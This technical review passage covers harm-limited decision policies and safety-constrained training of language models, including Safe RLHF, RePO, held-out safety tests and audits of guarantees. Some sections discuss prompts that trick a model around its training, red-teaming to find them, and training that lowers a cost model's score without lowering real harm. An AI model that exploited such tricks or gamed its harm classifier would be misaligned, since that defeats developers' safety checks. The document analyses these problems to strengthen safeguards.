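The paper treats the probability of assignment to the persuasion group as known but does not state it. About 62% of the test participants had been assigned to that group, which suggests that the trial was not balanced and that the weighted version of the method is the right one. It is also unclear whether the "dialogue-length variables" that the appendix lists among the inputs for prediction describe the experimental conversation. If they do, nobody could know them before deciding whether to offer the conversation, and the treatment might affect them, so the proof would not cover a policy that uses them.

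### How firm the 2.5% is

The test results cannot confirm that the policy meets the limit. With an estimate of 2.5% and a standard error of 0.9 points, a 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 4.3%. Even with an estimate of 2.0%, ruling out a value above 2.5% with 95% confidence would have required a test group of about 6,400 people. The evidence that treating everyone would break the limit is also weak, because 3.9% is only about 1.3 standard errors above 2.5%. These are also estimates of an upper bound on harm, so the true harm could be zero under every policy in the table. The claim that the policy meets the limit therefore has to rest on the theorem and its assumptions.

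The theorem's guarantee applies to an average over both datasets and people. Suppose many companies each ran their own trial and kept 999 calibration records, and every flag was a real case of harm. Their policies would have an average harm rate of 2.5%, but nearly half would be above that, and about one in twenty would be above 3.3%. The held-out safety test for insulin instead limits how often a dataset leads to a policy that breaks the limit. A company that wanted that kind of assurance here would need a lower $\alpha$.

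Like other limits on an average, this one allows the harm to be concentrated in one group. Jin and Egami suggest running the calibration separately within each group that needs protection, which keeps the finite-sample guarantee but requires enough records from every group. The rate is also a share of everyone, including people who don't get the treatment. That makes little difference when the policy treats 91% of people, but a policy that treats only 10% could harm a quarter of the people it treats and still meet a limit of 2.5%.

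The definition of success matters just as much. Someone who would score 49 after a neutral chat and 51 after the persuasive one counts as harmed, but someone who would go from 60 to 95 does not, because both of those scores are failures. A designer worried about people becoming more extreme would need a different outcome, such as a final score below 90, and a new calibration. The limit also does not cover other effects, such as distress or a loss of trust in real experts.

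Trial volunteers may also differ from the people who would use such a chatbot elsewhere. If they differ only in recorded facts, further weighting can correct for this, provided the analyst knows or can estimate how common each type of person is in both populations. Weighting cannot correct for a change in the chatbot, because a new version of the language model is a new treatment with its own $m_1(x)$, and old records do not show whom it would harm.

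### Assuming how the two outcomes are related

The worst case can be medically implausible. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, recount the history of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and mortality was about 6 percentage points lower with the drug. American regulators approved it in 2001, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 as evidence of adverse effects accumulated. On the trial's figures alone, the drug could have killed as many as 25% of all patients, each of whom would have lived without it. In that case it would also have saved all of the 31% who would have died without it, a combination few doctors would consider plausible.

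Wu and colleagues replace the worst case with an assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ among people with the same recorded facts, the share of harmed people is

$$m_0(1-m_1)-\rho\sqrt{m_0(1-m_0)\,m_1(1-m_1)}.$$

With success rates of 0.7 and 0.4, the correlation can range from −0.80, where 30% of people are harmed, to 0.53, where none are. If an expert judges that the correlation is not negative, the upper bound on the share harmed falls to $m_0(1-m_1)$, or 12%. A minimum correlation of 0.1 would lower the bound to about 10%.

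Assuming a positive correlation is often reasonable in medicine, because a patient in good general health tends to do better with or without a drug, but it is less obviously so for persuasion. Open-minded people may give up a theory after almost any conversation, which would make the correlation positive. But some people who would have dropped the theory by themselves may defend it when a chatbot tells them they are wrong. A trial that gives each person one conversation cannot show whether the correlation is positive.

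In the example of groups A and B, assuming that the correlation is not negative lowers the highest possible harm rate from 0.30 to 0.12 in A and from 0.10 to 0.07 in B. Treating everyone then gives a harm rate of at most 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.095, which is under the limit of 0.11, and the gain rises from 0.16 to 0.25. If the assumption is false, the harm rate could be as high as 0.20. One of the methods that exceeded the limit in Jin and Egami's simulations relied on the same assumption. The simulated outcomes had the most negative correlation possible, so the result shows how badly the method can fail but not how often it would.

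Wu and colleagues also derive the best policy for a known harm rate. It treats people when the share helped exceeds $1+\lambda$ times the share harmed, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. For analysts who make no assumption about the correlation, they offer a pessimistic version that uses the same worst-case bound as Jin and Egami. But that version has no calibration step, so whether it meets the limit depends on how well the success rates are estimated.

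A compromise they call the conservative strategy has a more serious problem. It caps the possible harm at, say, its 90th percentile across people, and Wu and colleagues wrongly conclude that the true harm rate is then under the limit with probability at least 90%. Suppose the possible harm is 1% for nine people in ten and 50% for the tenth, and the treatment helps on average in both groups. The cap is 1%, so a policy that treats everyone would appear to have a harm rate of at most 1%. But the cap ignores the higher risk to the tenth person. The actual worst case is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 5.9%, and no probability is involved.

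### Harm over several decisions

Conformal policy learning covers a single decision with two possible outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea of individual harm to sequences of decisions and to outcomes measured on a scale. Its first example has four imaginary patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and harms patients in only a quarter of the decisions. Choosing surgery over medication the second time therefore raises the total outcome by one but makes two of the four patients worse off.

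The method first picks a reference action, such as medication, and estimates the probability that another action leads to a worse outcome. It subtracts this probability, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$, from each recorded outcome. An ordinary algorithm then learns a policy from the altered records.

To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, a standard way to link two separate distributions into a joint one. If the outcomes of actions $a$ and $a'$ have means $r_a$ and $r_{a'}$, standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ and correlation $\rho$, the probability that $a$ does worse is

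$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_{a'}-r_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The formula gives a harm rate of 36% if the correlation is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.9 and zero if it is 1. The data cannot tell these cases apart, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. The formula also requires both outcomes to be normally distributed, which analysts can at least check.

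The finite-sample theorems assume no hidden influences, a linear value function, and the same completeness and coverage conditions as the fitted value functions for sepsis. They bound the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best policy for the chosen penalty but, as with the penalty for hazardous sepsis doses, not the harm itself. Li and colleagues point out that each penalty corresponds to some limit on harm, but to find the penalty for a given limit, a designer would have to estimate the harm under the assumed correlation. The method also compares only the immediate outcomes of each decision, so a treatment that makes a patient worse this month and much better next year counts as harmful.

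Li and colleagues applied the method to the treatment of HIV, with monthly records of 8,916 patients over five years and four possible combinations of drugs. They call this a real-world dataset, but the patients are synthetic, generated for research on reinforcement learning. With the correlation set to 0, the estimates were as follows:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
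| Past treatment | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned, no penalty for harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned, penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Learned, penalty of 5 | 5.11 | 8% |
| Learned, penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 7% |

The largest penalty reduced the estimated harm by about three quarters and the estimated outcome by 16%. Both estimates re-weight single decisions instead of whole histories, so they describe patients in the states that past treatment led to, which a new policy would change.

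The check on the correlation is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with correlations of 0.5 and 1, and the penalised policies still had much lower estimated harm than the others. But the harm rate for the policy without a penalty is 26.8% at all three correlations, and the rates for past treatment and a random policy do not change either. According to the formula, a fixed policy's harm rate should change with the correlation. If these three rates were calculated at only one correlation, the comparisons at the other two do not show how much harm the penalty prevents.

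## Language models trained under a harm limit

In the trial on conspiracy theories, the chatbot was the treatment, and the policy determined who should talk to it. A language model can also be the policy. The situation $x$ is a prompt, the action $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes that answer. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting those preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which conflict when a user asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately and makes harm a constraint.

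### Two scores and a moving penalty

Their annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model $\hat r(x,y)$ learns from the first ranking and a cost model $\hat c(x,y)$ from the second. The cost model assumes that people judge answer $y$ more harmful than answer $y'$ with probability

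$$\sigma\big(\hat c(x,y)-\hat c(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 2 between the scores, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, which places the boundary between safe and harmful answers at zero.

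They first wrote the constraint as $\hat c(x,y)\le 0$ for every answer the model might give. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[\hat c(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the averages run over prompts and over the model's own answers. Write $V(\theta)$ and $C(\theta)$ for the two averages. Training alternates between two updates:

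$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\big[V(\theta)-\lambda\,C(\theta)\big],$$

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(C(\theta)-d\big).$$

The first moves the model towards answers with high reward and low penalised cost. The second raises the multiplier $\lambda$ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers $\lambda$ when the cost is under it. With $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, an average cost 5 points over the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 5% in one update. Two further terms, omitted here, keep the model close to its starting point.

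Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, collecting new answers and labels and training new reward and cost models each time. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also rated the final model as more helpful. Human labels are better evidence than scores from the cost model used in training, but these labels cover only one set of prompts, and the paper doesn't prove a limit on harm.

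### The multiplier in theory and in training

Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that a CMDP with limits on average costs has no duality gap, so the best value under the constraints equals the value of the penalised problem at the right multipliers. The result holds when the designer can choose among all policies and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition).

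A neural network can represent only some policies, and it may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies even if it can represent each one. This can create a gap between the constrained problem and its penalized version. In the example of groups A and B, if the policy must treat all or none of each group, the best policy within the limit of 0.11 treats only A, for a gain of 0.15. With a penalty, treating A is worth $0.15-0.05\lambda$ and treating everyone is worth $0.25-0.20\lambda$, so the better choice changes at $\lambda=0.67$. Below that value, the algorithm treats everyone, and $\lambda$ rises because the side-effect rate of 0.20 is over the limit. Above it, the algorithm treats only A, and $\lambda$ falls because the rate of 0.05 is under the limit.

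Training therefore swings between the two policies and treats everyone in about 40% of rounds. Averaged over the rounds, the side-effect rate is 0.11 and the gain is 0.19, which is the value of the penalised problem. But neither policy has that rate and gain, and a designer who stops training at the wrong moment deploys the one with a side-effect rate of 0.20. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the same objection to training language models with a multiplier. The guarantee holds only on average, and averaging the parameters of a large model is not an option. A network that changes gradually may swing less than this example, but the theory does not ensure that its last version meets the limit.

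### A bound on each update, and what happened in tests

Researchers in robotics had already tried to keep every version of a policy within the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived an update that provably does so if the starting policy does, but its steps are too small to be practical. Their usable algorithm, CPO, takes the best step inside a "trust region", where the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most an average of $\Delta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It estimates the new cost as if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The true cost after the update is then at most

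$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest effect, in any state, that one step of the new policy has on the expected long-run cost.

The bound is very loose when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound provides no guarantee in this case.

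It also assumes an exact solution to each update. Because their policies had thousands of parameters, Achiam and colleagues had to approximate the cost and the trust region, and estimate the quantities from samples. They expected this to cause violations, so they added a recovery step that only lowers the cost, and an extra cost for states that a learned model predicts will lead to danger. In simulated tasks with walking robots, CPO stayed close to the limit. A multiplier method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With that method, one four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, and then its costs rose faster than the multiplier.

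OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a standard set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms, including how well they avoid serious mistakes while learning. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, anticipated a shift from training in simulation to training in the real world, where those mistakes would matter more. Later work was less favourable to CPO than the first experiments. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) reported that approximation errors prevent CPO from fully meeting its constraints in more complicated environments. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) found that PPO-Lagrangian, the combination of algorithms that Safe RLHF uses, often broke its limits during training on OpenAI's tasks.

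*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to a stricter kind of constraint and notes that its bounds, like those for CPO, still leave out the error from estimating costs.

### A statistical test on held-out prompts

An alternative is to let training do what it can and then test the finished model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the split-and-test scheme from the insulin work to Safe RLHF, with prompts in place of patient records. The candidate model answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If $\bar c$ is the average of $m$ scores and $s$ their standard deviation, the model passes when

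$$\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;d,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found". During training it uses a stricter version of the constraint with a wider margin, so that the candidate is likely to pass.

The test needs far less data than the insulin test, which had to re-weight old records, because a developer can give old prompts to a new model and score its answers. Every answer has the same weight, however much the model has changed. With 4,000 prompts, $\delta=0.1$ and scores with a standard deviation of 10, the margin is only 0.2. Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the scores are bounded.

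The experiments used three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, trained on public preference data. The guarantee was checked by running the procedure 30 times with the smallest model, 1,000 training prompts and $\delta=0.1$. No run returned a model over the limit. Thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% the guarantee allows. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

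Another experiment used 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts to compare the methods under five harm limits, with one run at each. Ordinary Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's answers more harmless than those of Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

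Chittepu and colleagues weaken the guarantee by training the cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels. As a result, a score of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers. If every score were 5 points lower, the cost model would fit the comparisons equally well, but a more harmful language model could pass. The two training methods can still be compared with each other, because both use the same cost model, but "average cost below zero" no longer corresponds to a definite level of harm.

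The other weak point is the fallback, because the proof counts "no solution found" as safe. That is more reasonable when the fallback is a patient's current dose. A developer might go back to the model from before safety training, which gave harmful answers more than half the time in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Even when a guarantee on the average score is correct, the model can still give harmful answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Suppose scores above zero are harmful and a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of the two answers is harmful. The model can also lower the average by making harmless answers even more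 cautious, without making the harmful answer any safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces negative scores with zero before averaging. It maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max\{\hat c(x,y),0\}\big].$$

The two answers now have an average cost of 2.5, and only changing the harmful one can reduce it. The corresponding constraint is that no answer may have a positive score. Slater's condition fails here, because a cost that cannot be negative cannot be strictly below a limit of zero. The penalty $\lambda$ therefore never falls, unlike a Lagrange multiplier. It would keep rising as long as any harmful answers remained, so Peng and colleagues cap it. With the cap, their theorem about the strict constraint no longer applies, and nothing limits how many harmful answers remain.

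They started from the same Alpaca model as Dai and colleagues and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on the preference data, without reinforcement learning.

| Training | Average cost | Harmful answers, by cost model | Harmful answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |

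The Safe RLHF model's average cost is far below zero, yet the cost model still rates 9.4% of its answers as harmful. The effect is larger with Llama3.2-3B, where Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92 with 23.3% harmful answers, and RePO reached −12.43 with 8.5%. The average reward rose slightly for both models, so RePO did not reduce harm by making answers less helpful. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, as Wei (2026), one of its co-authors, notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*.

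*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty but applies it after averaging, as $\lambda\max\{\mathbb E[\hat c]-d,\,0\}$ with a fixed $\lambda$. The scores −10 and 5 average below the limit of zero, so the harmful answer incurs no penalty. The method enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer because, according to the paper, a constraint on the worst possible answer would make training brittle. Its bound on the violation resembles the one for Sun's trade-off rule and requires a large enough penalty.

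*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this type had only experimental support. It models a conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end and proves that two multiplier algorithms, which use human comparisons without fitting a reward model, converge to the best constrained policy. It also proves that the number of updates and human comparisons they need grows only polynomially.

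Convergence does not guarantee that the policies run during training are safe. This matters when people have to read answers from deliberately altered models so that the algorithm can learn from their reactions. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run in training, including the altered ones, to meet all the harm limits, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. Vignola and colleagues wanted the same kind of safety for robots, starting with the first episode.

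### Overlap becomes a question about prompts

Lack of overlap between old and new actions is seldom a problem for language models. Wei calls it impractical to assume that old records cover everything a policy might do, but a developer who can sample new answers does not need that assumption. The training prompts may still fail to cover what users ask, because the developer does not choose users' questions.

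Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. A shift in prompts can raise the harm rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and to 40% of prompts that use a certain trick to get around its training. If 1% of the test prompts use the trick, the overall harm rate is 0.5%. If the trick spreads after release and reaches 10% of prompts, the rate rises to 4.1%.

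The developer could re-weight the test prompts to match a new mixture if the test included every kind of prompt, but rare kinds are often missing. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 has a 67% chance of being absent from a random sample of 4,000, and re-weighting cannot correct for its absence. Attacking the model on purpose, as Dai and colleagues did, can find such prompts. This improves coverage but changes the mixture, so a harm rate measured on those prompts is not the rate ordinary users would see.

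Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges. In longer conversations, recordings of an older model are less likely to contain the situations that a new model creates, because the situation at the tenth turn depends on what the model wrote in the first nine. The developer would have to run whole conversations between the new model and either people or a realistic simulation of them.

The cost model also has the ordinary overlap problem, because it learned from answers that earlier models wrote. If training pushes the language model towards a new style of answer, the cost model has to extrapolate. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting fresh labels in each round. Peng and colleagues used one cost model, from the first round of Safe RLHF, both to train their models and to produce the cost-model figures in the table.

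### What the cost model misses

Every guarantee based on a cost model limits the score that model assigns. Correct specification here means that the score measures harm, even on answers that training has optimised to score well.

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a model's answers as harmful. It misses 30% of harmful answers and never flags a safe one. If the true harm rate is $h$, then $0.70\,h=0.01$, so $h$ is about 1.4%. More generally, with a miss rate $m$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a flagged share $q$,

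$$h=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

False alarms work in the opposite direction. If the classifier also flagged 0.5% of safe answers, the true rate would be about 0.7%.

A high-confidence test does not correct this error. With 4,000 prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound on the flagged share would be about 1.2%, which is below the true rate of 1.4%. More prompts would move the bound closer to 1%, further below the true rate.

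The calculation also assumes that the miss rate stays at 30% after training, which is optimistic. Suppose half of the original model's answers were harmful. In every 100 answers, the classifier would flag 35 of the harmful ones and miss 15. Training penalises only what the classifier detects, so in the worst case it would eliminate 34 of the 35 flagged answers and leave the other 15 as they were. The flagged share would be 1%, as before, but the true harm rate would be 16% and the miss rate 94%. Real training probably does better, because a model that learns to refuse one harmful request tends to refuse similar ones. It could also do worse, if the model finds new kinds of harmful answers that get low scores from the classifier.

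The results for Alpaca suggest that part of this happens. Safe RLHF cut harmful answers by a factor of six according to the cost model, from 56.0% to 9.4%, but by a factor of 1.6 according to GPT-4. RePO cut them by a factor of about 14 according to the cost model and about 2.7 according to GPT-4. SACPO, the only method that did not train against the cost model's scores, did worse than Safe RLHF according to the cost model and better according to GPT-4. With Llama3.2-3B, however, it did worse according to both.

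GPT-4 also rated RePO the safest, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are not overfitting. This supports their ranking, and some of the improvement is clearly real. But the cost model and GPT-4 mostly judged answers to different prompts, and GPT-4 was stricter from the start, so the table cannot show how much of the difference between their ratings comes from training against the cost model's score.

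There is also no perfect standard for measuring a cost model. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time. The cost model from the first round classified 95.6% of test answers correctly, and those from the next two rounds about 85%, possibly because the later answers were harder to judge. When harm is rare, a classifier with 86% accuracy can flag far more answers than are harmful. If its errors were equally common among safe and harmful answers, it would flag about 16% of the answers from a model whose true harm rate was 2.45%.

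To cite a held-out test in a safety case, a developer therefore needs a current estimate of the miss rate, based on human labels of the finished model's answers. In the example with a true rate of 1.4%, only about four in every 1,000 unflagged answers are harmful, so people would have to read several thousand of them to estimate the miss rate with any precision.

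## How an outsider can check a guarantee

A developer can measure and honestly report how many harmful answers its cost model misses, but an outside auditor also has to allow for the possibility that a company chooses the classifier's inputs. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem on platforms that recommend posts and videos, where regulators increasingly treat a measured rate of harmful exposure as evidence of compliance.

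### Lowering the score without lowering the harm

A platform often has several versions of the same content, with different thumbnails, captions, paraphrases or summaries. A classifier may give these versions very different scores even though they do the same harm. In the main example, a harmful item scores 0.95 in its original version and 0.15 in an altered one. Switching to the altered version cuts the platform's measured harm by more than four fifths without reducing the harm users see. This can also happen unintentionally, as when training favours harmful answers that a cost model scores too low.

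To repair this, Burnat and Davidson group the versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. They call this the semantic envelope. Switching between versions no longer changes the score, so the platform has to show less content from the high-scoring groups. To form the groups, the auditor publishes a list of allowed changes, has people judge whether each pair of versions still means the same, and sets a threshold for accepting a pair. One group in the paper has four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs, taken from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech classifiers.

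The new score also gives an upper bound on true harm. Let $H$ be the share of recommendations that are really harmful and $M$ the average envelope score. Let $s$ be the lowest envelope score of any group labelled harmful, and $b$ the largest possible share of recommendations whose label is wrong. Then, whatever mix of content the platform chooses,

$$H\le\frac{M}{s}+b.$$

Each recommendation from a group labelled harmful adds at least $s$ to the total score, so these can make up at most $M/s$ of all recommendations. Adding $b$ accounts for harmful items labelled harmless. With $M=0.20$, $s=0.90$ and $b=0.18$, the true share of harmful recommendations is at most $M/s + b$, or about 0.40.

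The bound is useless if the classifier misses every version of some harmful item. If the highest score in one harmful group is 0.05, then $M/s$ is 4, which rules nothing out because a share can never exceed 1. Burnat and Davidson would report such groups separately as uncertified. A stricter test of which versions mean the same thing can also weaken the bound. In a small example, raising the acceptance threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 split one harmful pair, which left a harmful version alone in its group and lowered $s$ from 0.85 to 0.10.

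The labelling error $b$ is hard to establish. High average agreement between annotators is not enough, because the platform can concentrate on the few items with wrong labels. If a single harmful item has a harmless label and a low score, the platform could show only that item. Burnat and Davidson therefore want at least three people to label every version, and an upper confidence bound on the error for each. But three unanimous labels only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 63%. Lowering that bound to below 18% takes 16 unanimous labels per version. Even then, $b$ limits the error only on average, and a platform that discovers which labels are wrong can do worse. Burnat and Davidson have not yet tried the procedure with real annotators.

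In Burnat and Davidson's experiments, a simulated platform chose the most profitable mix of content that kept its score under a limit. With a limit of 0.20, all of its recommendations were harmful under direct scoring, compared with 7.4% under the envelope. Over 500 randomly generated catalogues, the envelope reduced the average from 100% to 11.6%. It also reduced the platform's utility from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real platform would have a reason to resist the change. In a further test that took its groups from HateCheck but still used invented scores, harmful exposure fell from 47.2% to 17.2%. Burnat and Davidson gave every harmful item in the random catalogues a low-scoring version that was also slightly more profitable, so these results show how badly direct scoring can fail but not how often it does.

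### An audit, assumption by assumption

A developer who claims a guarantee for a policy is similarly free to choose the records, the cost model and the test. Lyft's "auditable by design" mostly amounts to being able to solve the same program again. That doesn't check those choices, so an auditor has to examine each assumption separately.

| Assumption | What to request | What to compute | What a pass does not show |
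|---|---|---|---|
| The propensities are right | The probability of each action, logged when the decision was made, and any later overrides | How often each action occurred among records with similar logged probabilities, by subgroup | That nothing unrecorded shifted the probabilities |
| Overlap | Everything the old policy used as input, and the new policy's action probabilities | Average weight, largest weights and effective sample size in each subgroup | That combinations too rare to test have any support |
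| Correct specification | The fitted outcome and cost models, and records kept out of the fitting | Predicted against observed outcomes, by action and subgroup | That the models are right where there are no records |
| Unconfoundedness | What the decision-makers could see, and outcomes that the action cannot affect | Negative controls, and the strength of hidden influence that would break the limit | That no such influence exists |
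| The search did not exploit chance | The frozen policy, the limit, the test code and the number of earlier attempts | The safety test on records the developer never saw | That future cases will resemble those records |
| The measure captures the harm | The definition of harm, the labelling instructions and the raw cases | The miss rate, from people who do not know the scores, and the scores of equivalent versions | That harms outside the definition are rare |

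Propensities logged at decision time are much more reliable than propensities estimated later, because an estimate depends on a model that may itself be wrong. Logged propensities are also easy to test. Among 1,000 records with a logged probability of 0.2, between about 175 and 225 should show the action. A count outside that range suggests that the log is faulty or that staff override the system. The test needs repeating within subgroups, since a logged 0.2 may be an average of 0.1 for frail patients and 0.3 for the others. The test cannot detect this difference if nobody recorded frailty.

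Checking weights by subgroup matters just as much. Suppose doctors gave a drug to half of 9,800 ordinary patients, but to only two of 200 patients with kidney disease, and the new policy would treat everyone. The weights are 2 for the ordinary treated patients and 100 for the two with kidney disease. The effective sample size is about 2,500 overall, but only 2 among patients with kidney disease. Even if neither had a side effect, the true rate in that group could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. If the developer capped the largest weights, as Lyft's team did, the auditor should also compute the estimate without the cap.

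To check calibration, the auditor compares a model's predictions with outcomes in records that were not used to fit it. If a cost model predicts side effects in 10% of a set of treated patients, about 10% of them should have had one. The auditor should weight the records to resemble the patients the new policy would treat. Good calibration in group A would not have ruled out the regression's error in group B, which had no treated patients to compare the prediction with.

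A negative control is an outcome that the action cannot have affected. For example, a coupon sent on Monday cannot change how often someone rode the week before. If riders with coupons rode more in that earlier week, even after weighting, the weights did not make the two groups comparable, and the estimated effect on later rides is suspect. The control must not be one of the facts used to compute the weights, because weighting on it would make the groups match on it automatically. Passing this check rules out only hidden influences that would also have affected the control. For example, a doctor's impression that a patient is frail could affect survival without affecting the control outcome.

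The auditor needs to run the safety test on records the developer has never had access to, and the developer must hand over a fixed policy before the test begins. An auditor who allows five attempts needs a Bonferroni correction, with each test at the 1% level to keep the total error rate at 5%. Fresh records from the same hospital protect against overfitting, but any hidden influence on the old records probably affects the new ones too.

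### Authentic records and readable rules

Companies may also offer tamper-evident logs, or a list of simple rules that describes a complicated policy. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested both on policies trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The log linked each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic code, and when Liu altered one reward in a copy, the verification program rejected the copy at the first step. Passing this check shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the policy is any good.

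Liu extracted rules of the form "in this kind of situation, take this action" from the records of eight independently trained policies. In one experiment, the policy also had to follow any rule that applied during training. The share of test steps covered by a rule rose from 47.7% to 76.1%, but where a rule applied, it agreed with the trained network's own choice only 67.6% of the time, down from 88.7%. Both changes occurred in all eight policies. An auditor who looked only at coverage would have wrongly concluded that the rules described the policy better than before.

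Part of the reason is a lack of overlap. Once a rule forces an action, the records no longer include the alternatives, so no later evidence can count against the rule. Liu's program extracted the rules again six times during training and never withdrew one.

Liu uses "overlap" differently, to mean the share of rules that two policies have in common. Two of the policies shared 58% of their combined rules and had no conflicting rules in the 77 situations they both covered. On 10,000 fresh states, however, they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, while random choices between the two possible actions would agree 50% of the time. The situations were defined coarsely, with only four levels for each measurement, which may explain some of the disagreement. The task is also far simpler than a dosing decision, so the figures themselves do not apply to medicine.

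### Identical logs, opposite answers

An outsider can use logs to refute a claim of overlap. If a developer claims that every patient had at least a 1% chance of treatment, but none of the 500 patients in some group received it, the claim is almost certainly false, because this would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. No such calculation can rule out hidden influences, so logs cannot prove unconfoundedness.

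Suppose two hospitals have 100,000 patients each. Both gave a drug to 40,000 patients, and 800 of those (2%) had a side effect. The first hospital chose whom to treat effectively at random, so the drug would also have caused the side effect in 2% of the untreated patients. At the second, doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked vulnerable, and it would have caused the side effect in 4% of the untreated patients. A policy of treating everyone would therefore cause side effects in 2.0% of patients at the first hospital and 3.2% at the second. If the limit is 2.5%, only the first hospital should adopt the policy. But the two hospitals' logs can be identical if nobody recorded which patients looked vulnerable.

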